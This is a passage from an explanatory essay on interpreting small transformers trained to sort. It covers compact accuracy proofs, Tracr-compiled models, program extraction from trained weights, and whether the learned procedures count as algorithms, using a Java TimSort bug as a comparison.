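| Avoid checking all combinations of three | 2 million | 70.2% |
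| Also reduce the QK table to its main pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Simplify the last number's direct effect on the logits in a crude way | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The guarantees weaken because a proof must assume that the parts of the model the explanation leaves out take whatever values would harm the model's performance most. Researchers often test explanations less strictly, by removing the unexplained parts or replacing them with averages.

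Computing the worst case of each part of a calculation separately can make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose the right number's lead is the sum of two quantities, f and g. In case A, f is 10 and g is between −9 and −8. In case B, f is 0 and g is between 1 and 2. The lead is at least 1 in both cases, but adding the worst f to the worst g gives 0 − 9 = −9, which combines f from case B with g from case A. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this problem by first adding the average of g in each case to f. That gives 1.5 in both cases, and the remaining variation subtracts at most 0.5, so the bound is 1. Without this trick, the guarantee of 70.2% in the table would be only 34.9%, for about the same amount of computation.

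The harder problem is what the researchers call *structureless* error. In the QK table, one pattern (larger numbers get more attention) is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The rest looks like noise and does little harm. But this table is the product of several matrices. If a proof simplifies each matrix separately and assumes that the small errors combine in the worst way, its bound on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guarantees essentially nothing.

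A hundred errors of size 0.01 add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but if their signs are random, the total is usually around 0.1. The errors in a trained model probably behave more like the random case, but a proof can't use that without a reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists. They suggest that later work could replace worst-case bounds with estimates for the typical case.

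The loss would be worse for a sorter, since a list is sorted only if every step is right. Suppose we could guarantee 95.3% accuracy for each step but knew nothing about how the errors overlap. The guarantee for whole lists would fall to 53% for ten steps and to zero for 22.

Even a strong bound of this kind guarantees less than a loop invariant does, because it applies to only one trained model and one list length, and it allows some failures.

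### Later work on such guarantees

Gross and colleagues' models had no MLP, whereas the sorter from which Huang and colleagues extracted a program did. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the method to an MLP in a model that adds numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 59. They found that the MLP approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each neuron. Using known error bounds for such sums, they could bound the MLP's error for all inputs without trying each one. Their explanation is specific to this kind of addition, so an MLP in a sorter would need its own explanation.

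A proof can also show which of several explanations is best. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier papers had explained the same networks in different ways. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful bound on accuracy from those explanations, but using their own, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the models, in a third of the time it takes to try every input.

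The method is safe to use with a doubtful explanation because Wu and colleagues require the checking program to return a valid lower bound whatever explanation it receives. A false explanation can make the bound useless but not too high. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, where a good explanation gives a tight bound from a short proof.

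So far, people have had to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe a model's internal vectors, at many layers at once, as combinations of a few features. One general recipe could in principle turn any crosscoder into a proof. The method gives meaningful bounds for single MLP layers, but the errors are still too large to give any for a whole model.

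ARC looks for good estimates instead of guarantees. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small models trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The models ARC has studied most are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time. The challenge is to estimate a model's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as running it on random inputs does.

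The smallest of the three models that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and handles two numbers, so its only task is to identify the smaller one. For some inputs, it compares slightly different multiples of the two numbers. The multipliers agree to about 1 part in 2,000, so the model errs only when the numbers are nearly equal. From this, ARC used a handful of operations to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by random testing would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

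For a model with 32 parameters, ARC's estimate was about as efficient as random testing. For one with 432 parameters, which handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, ARC has explained some of the neurons but has no estimate that is competitive with random testing. Qi and Zhong's sorters have about 15,000 parameters. They are a different kind of network, and their weights may be easier to interpret, but the comparison suggests that explaining them fully would be difficult.

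### Starting from the program

Researchers use all these methods to find out what trained weights do. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) instead starts with a program written in RASP and compiles it into the weights of a transformer, with no training.

Tracr first finds the values each variable in the program can take. It then turns each operation into an attention head or an MLP, assigns these to layers and reserves separate entries in the model's vectors for each variable. One of Lindner and colleagues' examples is the RASP sort that places each item by counting the smaller ones. Tracr can't compile the original tie-breaking rule for repeated values, so the researchers add a small amount to each number based on its position. With steps of 0.1, [8, 3, 5, 3] becomes [8.0, 3.1, 5.2, 3.3], and all four ranks differ.

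The purpose of the program is known from the start, so a person can prove the sort correct in the usual way. The compiled weights then inherit this proof within certain limits:

- The vocabulary and the maximum length are fixed when Tracr compiles the program, because it has to list every possible value in advance. The textbook proof has no maximum length.
- Softmax still gives excluded items some weight. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100, so an excluded item gets about e^(−100), or 4 × 10^(−44), times the weight of a selected one, which is far too little to matter.
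- MLPs that work with discrete values are exact lookup tables, but those that work with continuous quantities only approximate the intended function. Tracr fits the approximation to the values that can actually occur.
- As with any compiler, a bug in Tracr could produce weights that don't match the program.

A compiled sorter also provides no evidence about trained ones, even if they sort equally well. When Lindner and colleagues compressed their compiled sorter into smaller vectors, they saw how easily two models can sort equally well but compute the answer differently. They trained only one matrix, which translates between the large and small vectors, and left all the other weights as Tracr had set them. The loss penalized wrong answers and any difference between the layer outputs of the original and compressed models.

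The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original compiled model, where 1 means the same direction. The compiled model uses a separate vector entry for each place a number might go, while the compressed model seems to store the place as a single quantity. So even this small amount of training changed how the model sorts, and measuring its accuracy would not have revealed the change.

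## Is it right to call these procedures algorithms?

Researchers who study transformers trained to sort usually call the procedures they find algorithms, and both Huang and colleagues and Gatmiry and colleagues use the word in their titles. Whether the word fits depends on how it is defined, and on whether the claim is that a model runs some algorithm or that it runs an algorithm *for sorting*.

### What counts as an algorithm

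Many programmers know the definition that Donald Knuth gave in the first volume of *The Art of Computer Programming* (1968). He lists five properties:

- Finiteness: an algorithm stops after a finite number of steps.
- Definiteness: each step has one precise meaning.
- Input: it takes zero or more inputs.
- Output: it produces one or more outputs, which have a specified relation to the inputs.
- Effectiveness: each operation is so basic that a person could do it exactly with pencil and paper.

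A forward pass has all five of Knuth's properties of an algorithm. It has a fixed number of layers, the weights and the number format determine every multiplication and rounding, and a person could do the arithmetic by hand. Generating a whole list may never finish, though, because a model with an end marker keeps writing until it predicts that marker. A model that gets stuck repeating the number 3 stops only if the surrounding program limits the output length.

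But an untrained transformer with random weights has the same five properties. Its random weights also produce a definite relation between its inputs and outputs. Knuth's list can't be used to distinguish a sorter from this model until someone specifies which relation is required, such as the two conditions on a sort.

Logicians use a stricter notion, the effective method, which must give a correct answer to every problem in its class. By that standard, a model that fails on even one list in its domain doesn't have an effective method for sorting those lists, even if we can describe every step it takes.

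### Between the function and the program

Computer scientists also distinguish an algorithm from the function it computes and from the programs that implement it. *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) illustrates this with sorting. Ann and Bob write different programs for mergesort, which sorts the two halves of a list and merges them, but both programs implement the same algorithm. Quicksort computes the same function with a different algorithm.

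The weights of a trained transformer correspond to a program, and we can learn about the function it computes by testing its accuracy. Calling the learned procedure an algorithm adds the claim that, between the program and the function, there is a method that we can describe without listing the weights and that a model with different weights could also use.

It is hard to say when two programs share an algorithm. Some differences clearly don't matter, such as doing two unrelated steps in the opposite order. Beyond such cases, *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* calls the judgment "really a subjective decision". Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise rule can capture the intuitive notion, partly because the answer can depend on how people intend to use the algorithms. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing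 bit string functions* (2014) replies that people are bound to disagree without a precise definition, so their disagreement is weak evidence that none is possible.

Experts disagree about what kind of thing an algorithm is. An article in Communications of the ACM reports that Yuri Gurevich and Yiannis Moschovakis gave very different answers at the same symposium. Gurevich works with abstract machines that move from state to state, while Moschovakis starts from recursive definitions. Gurevich (2016), in *What is an Algorithm?*, says a fully general definition is impossible because the notion is still evolving, although some kinds of algorithm are mature enough for exact analysis.

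Whether successor selection is the same algorithm as selection sort depends on which features matter to the person asking. Someone who cares about the order in which a method picks out the items could say yes, and someone who cares about swaps and memory would say no. Gatmiry and colleagues count single-stage and two-stage sorters as two algorithms, although both carry out successor selection. They also cite a similar dispute about networks that add numbers around a clock face. Zhong and colleagues (2023) described two solutions, the "Clock" and the "Pizza", and a later paper argued that some of the apparent differences are only different weights for the same algorithm.

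The number of algorithms we count depends on how much detail the description includes. But once we have chosen a level of detail, whether a model's weights fit the description is a factual question.

### Evidence from extracted programs

The best evidence that such descriptions can fit is the method Huang and colleagues used to extract their sorting and copying programs. The method first rewrites the whole model as a program in D-RASP. This is possible because the vector at each position is a sum. In a one-layer model, this vector starts as a token part plus a position part, so the attention score for a pair of positions has four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position.

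For one layer and one head, the full program has 13 lines:

```
4 lines   one table of scores for each of the four terms
2 lines   weighted averages of the tokens and of the positions
1 line    the MLP
5 lines   contributions to the logits
1 line    the prediction
```

The number of lines in the program grows very quickly with the size of the model. One model with four layers of four heads each became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

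The rewriting also requires replacing the model's layer normalization, which rescales each vector according to how spread out its entries are, with a fixed rescaling. This works only if the model's outputs stay nearly the same.

Next, the method removes lines by putting a gate on each connection. The gate either lets the signal through or replaces it with a constant. Training then closes as many gates as it can while keeping the outputs close to the original model's. In the sorter, this leaves five of the 13 lines. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method first removes large groups of them at once.

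In the last step, the method replaces learned tables and functions with ready-made operations such as "equal" where it can. It replaced 34% of the attention tables in the published programs, 30% of the output tables and 19% of the MLP operations. Most of the operations are still learned ones that a person has to interpret.

Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if a pruned program gives the same answer as the model on at least 90% of random inputs. A single different token makes the whole answer count as different. They trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. The table shows the results for the best model they found for each task:

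| Tasks | Accurate on longer inputs? | Number of tasks | Successful extractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic tasks | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The three failed algorithmic tasks were copying lists of two repeating symbols, telling whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and binary addition. A formal language is a set of permitted strings, such as all strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row. For each language, the model had to identify which symbols could come next.

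Two models with very different weights learned what looks like the same method, a result that fits the distinction between programs and algorithms especially well. Both learned to find the most frequent letter in a string. The one-layer model's full program had 56 lines and the four-layer model's had more than 16 million, but pruning reduced both to equivalent three-line programs that measure how often each letter occurs and choose the most frequent.

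A failed extraction is only weak evidence that a model has no describable method. Huang and colleagues argue that models that fail on longer inputs probably don't contain a short program, so there is nothing to extract. But extraction also failed for five models that did well on longer inputs, because the fixed rescaling changed their outputs too much. One of these models learned the rule against three 0s in a row and made no errors at any tested length.

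The researchers also extracted programs from some models that did not succeed on long inputs. They trained ten models with different seeds on a task that interleaves three strings and asks for the more common bit in each. Two of the models yielded programs, although none of the ten reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs. Short programs and success on long inputs often go together in these experiments, but neither guarantees the other.

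### What a 90% match leaves open

A 90% match is a stricter test than it sounds because it applies to whole answers. For a list of 75 numbers, the program and the model must make the same 76 predictions, including the end marker. If disagreements were independent, a 90% match would mean they agreed on about 99.9% of single predictions. Huang and colleagues say they chose the threshold by common sense.

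The finished sorting program sorts only 90% of lists correctly, while the model sorts at least 97.8%. The parts that the method removed or simplified must therefore account for some of the model's accuracy. We can't tell from these averages which lists depend on those parts.

A high match rate also doesn't show by itself that a model uses a program's method. Selection sort would match this model's output on at least 97.8% of lists, because that is how often the model is right. That is higher than the extracted program's 90%, yet nobody thinks the model swaps items. The extracted program is better evidence of the method because its parts come from the model's weights, and because most of the model's answers stay the same when everything else is removed.

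Testing on random inputs can also miss differences between a model and the algorithm used to describe it. A perfect successor-selection program would match the single-stage sorters on almost every random list of 16 numbers, but not on runs of consecutive numbers, which are the most informative lists for understanding how these models work.

The final simplifications can also lower the match, and the 90% threshold applies before them. Two of the published programs ended at 80% and 86%. For both tasks, a model with a different architecture gave a finished program that matched at least 92% of the time, so each of the eight tasks has at least one finished program that meets the threshold.

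### Heuristics instead of an algorithm?

One objection to the word "algorithm" is that a trained model might combine many rough rules, none of which solves the task alone. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models do simple arithmetic this way. They found a small set of important neurons, each of which responds to a pattern in the numbers and raises the logits of answers that fit it.

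As an invented example, suppose a model has to add 47 and 38. One neuron might raise the scores of all answers between 80 and 90, and another the scores of all answers that end in 5. Neither rule alone gives the answer, but both favor 85. Nikankin and colleagues call such a set of rules a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work together in no particular order. They contrast it with both a robust algorithm and memorization.

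Qi and Zhong's model for ten different numbers can't store an answer for each input either, since it has far more possible inputs than parameters. But a model that doesn't store every answer could still use a collection of heuristics, and some findings seem to support this. The two heads in McDougall's puzzle model copy different blocks of numbers, and the layers of two-stage sorters specialize in different gaps.

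A method that divides a task into cases can still be an algorithm. Practical sorting programs, for example, often use one method for short lists and another for long ones. Whether a short description covers all the cases matters more. One largely does for successor selection, because the scores follow the same pattern whatever the last output is. The arithmetic neurons, however, follow many separate patterns, none of which is by itself a rule for adding.

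A good description should also predict behaviour that hadn't been observed when it was written. "The model writes the smallest number larger than the last output" predicts that a run of consecutive numbers is as easy to sort as any other list, which is false for some models. A description that includes the graded scores predicts that the model will confuse close numbers, and that training on longer lists will reduce this confusion because they contain more small gaps. Gatmiry and colleagues found both effects. This description is still short enough to call an algorithm, but the procedure it describes isn't quite a sorting algorithm, because it gives wrong answers for some lists.

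Nikankin and colleagues showed that a model can answer simple problems accurately using a process much less orderly than a textbook method. They studied general language models doing arithmetic, so their results don't show how a small network trained only to sort works.

### Can several descriptions fit the same model?

Even a description that fits a network may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) examined this in networks that computed simple logic functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough that the researchers could list all the candidate explanations. They found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, that one part could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could fit the same network.

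*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a more basic problem with how researchers test algorithmic descriptions of networks. They often match each variable in the algorithm to something in the network's internal vectors, then change the variable in both and check whether the outputs change in the same way. For a sorter, the variable might be "last output". Changing it from 3 to 5 inside the network should make the model write the next number after 5.

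This test needs a map between the variables and the vectors. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any function, however complicated, then under reasonable assumptions *any* network fits *any* algorithm. They also demonstrated this with language models that had random weights and couldn't complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. With a sufficiently flexible map, the models passed the test perfectly, because the map itself performed the computation that researchers would have credited to the model.

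An algorithmic description is informative about a network only if the map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables is too simple to solve the task itself. Most studies use linear maps, which adds the assumption that networks store information linearly.

The D-RASP method leaves less freedom than this. Its basic variables, the tokens and positions, come directly from the model's input, and its tables come from multiplying the model's own matrices. However, several pruned programs can still meet the 90% threshold. Huang and colleagues varied the pressure to remove lines and compared the resulting programs. For 10 of 21 models, every successful run gave the same program as the published one. For 17 of the 21, the remaining connections were always a subset of the published ones or included all of them. These results are reassuring about the method's consistency, but they don't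 show whether a different method would find a different explanation.

The way a model computes a function can also change during a single training run without changing its accuracy. The two programs for copying lists without repeated pairs came from the same run. The one that relies only on attention describes the model after 3,300 steps, and the one that stores runs of three tokens describes it at the end. The model copied more than 99% of the longest lists correctly at both points.

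### Ordinary programs have limits and faults too

These standards are arguably too strict, since ordinary programs also fail them. A sorting program on a real computer can only handle numbers that fit its number format and lists that fit in memory, yet we still say it runs an algorithm. A fixed vocabulary and a maximum length therefore don't disqualify a trained model on their own.

Ordinary sorting programs also contain errors. TimSort, which Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002 and Java later adopted, finds stretches of a list that are already in order, called runs, and merges them. It records the lengths of the runs waiting to be merged. Its code is supposed to ensure that each waiting run is longer than the next one, and longer than the next two together. This would limit how many runs can be waiting at once, so the Java programmers reserved a fixed amount of space for the recorded lengths.

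De Gouw, Rot and colleagues (2015), in *OpenJDK's java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken*, tried to prove the Java version correct with a verification tool and discovered that it wasn't. The code only checked the last few runs, which could leave an earlier violation in place:

```
lengths of the waiting runs:           120  80  25  20  30
25 is less than 20 + 30, so merge:     120  80  45  30
80 > 45 + 30 and 45 > 30, so stop
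but 120 < 80 + 45
```

On some very long lists, such violations let more runs build up than the record had room for, and the program crashed. The researchers constructed one such list. They fixed the code by making it check one run further back, and proved that the fixed version can't crash in this way. Java's developers enlarged the record instead, but Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) later found, in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, that the larger record could still be too small.

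We still call TimSort an algorithm even though it had a fault. But its programmers had written down a condition that the code was supposed to maintain. When the proof failed, that condition showed which step was wrong and what a correct step would have to do. The repair then covered every list, including those nobody had tested.

We can use the definition of sorting to recognize when a trained model's output is wrong, but not to find which weights are at fault. The training loss doesn't help us find them either, because it doesn't specify any steps. The usual remedy is to train the model more on the lists it got wrong, which changes many weights at once and doesn't guarantee that it will sort other lists correctly.

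A researcher's description of the model could act as a specification. If the model is supposed to perform successor selection, then after any output q, the next larger number in the list should get the highest score. We can check this in the tables of a small model. Qi and Zhong's model breaks this rule at the widest gaps, yet it still made those selections correctly. McDougall's puzzle model often attends most to the wrong number, and its OV circuit corrects for this. These departures from the specification don't mean that the attention scores need repair.

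When TimSort's code fails to maintain the condition it is meant to maintain, the programmers' intention determines which of the two is wrong. No programmer's intention determined a trained model's weights, so when the weights differ from a description of the procedure, the model may be faulty or the description may be incomplete. Only compiled models, such as those that Lindner and colleagues made with Tracr, come with a program that can be used to decide between these possibilities.

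Gurevich also argues that what counts as an algorithm matters for specifying, testing and verifying software. Trained sorters lack a specification, which is a more serious difference from ordinary programs than the fact that they make errors.

### Three separate claims

"This model has learned a sorting algorithm" can mean at least three things:

1. The model sorts every list in a stated domain.
2. It does so by a method that people can describe.
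3. That method is correct for all lists.

The following table compares some of the cases:

| | Sorts every list in a stated domain? | Describable method? | Method correct for all lists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection sort | Yes, by proof | Yes | Yes, by proof |
| TimSort in Java before 2015 | Not some very long lists | Yes | Not as written |
| Qi and Zhong's model for ten different numbers | Passed all 3,003 selections, but not in every order | Mostly | The ideal rule is, but the learned scores aren't |
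| Single-stage sorter trained on 16 numbers | Not runs of consecutive numbers | Mostly | The ideal rule is, but the learned scores aren't |
| Complete table of answers | Yes | Only as "look it up" | No, it has no entries for other lists |

A program can sort every list in a domain by looking up the answers in a table, without any interesting method. Trained models can come close to this. Huang and colleagues examined six models, none of them sorters, that were at least 99.4% accurate at the training lengths but did badly on longer inputs. Looking only at the training lengths, the researchers could extract programs from three of them. For the other three, replacing the layer normalization reduced the match to nearly zero. The method found no short program in these three models, even though they did their task almost perfectly at the training lengths.

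The evidence from trained sorters best supports the claim that they learn a describable method. It is reasonable to call successor selection an algorithm, since it is a definite method that different models can share and that a person could carry out by hand. The claim that a particular model runs this algorithm needs qualification, because the models that researchers have studied approximate it with graded scores that work for most gaps and fail for others.

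The third claim is easy to prove for the ideal method. Suppose the list has no repeats and the outputs so far are its j smallest numbers, in order. All the other numbers are larger than the last output, so the smallest number larger than the last output is the next one in order. Once the method writes it, the outputs are the j + 1 smallest numbers, in order. The same argument applies at every step until the list is complete, whatever its length.

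This proof has the same form as the one for selection sort, but it applies to a model only if the model picks the right number at every step. Nobody has proved that a trained sorter does this. Compact proofs have given lower bounds on accuracy for the related task of finding the largest number, but such bounds are weaker than a guarantee for every list.

For a model with a fixed vocabulary, "all lists" can only mean all the lists it can take as input. If it sorts lists without repeats from a vocabulary of 256, there are finitely many of these. The third claim then requires no more than the first does when applied to all of them. Two-stage sorters are almost perfect in tests up to the full vocabulary size, so the third claim may well be true of some of them. But random tests can't establish it, and there are far too many possible inputs to test them all.
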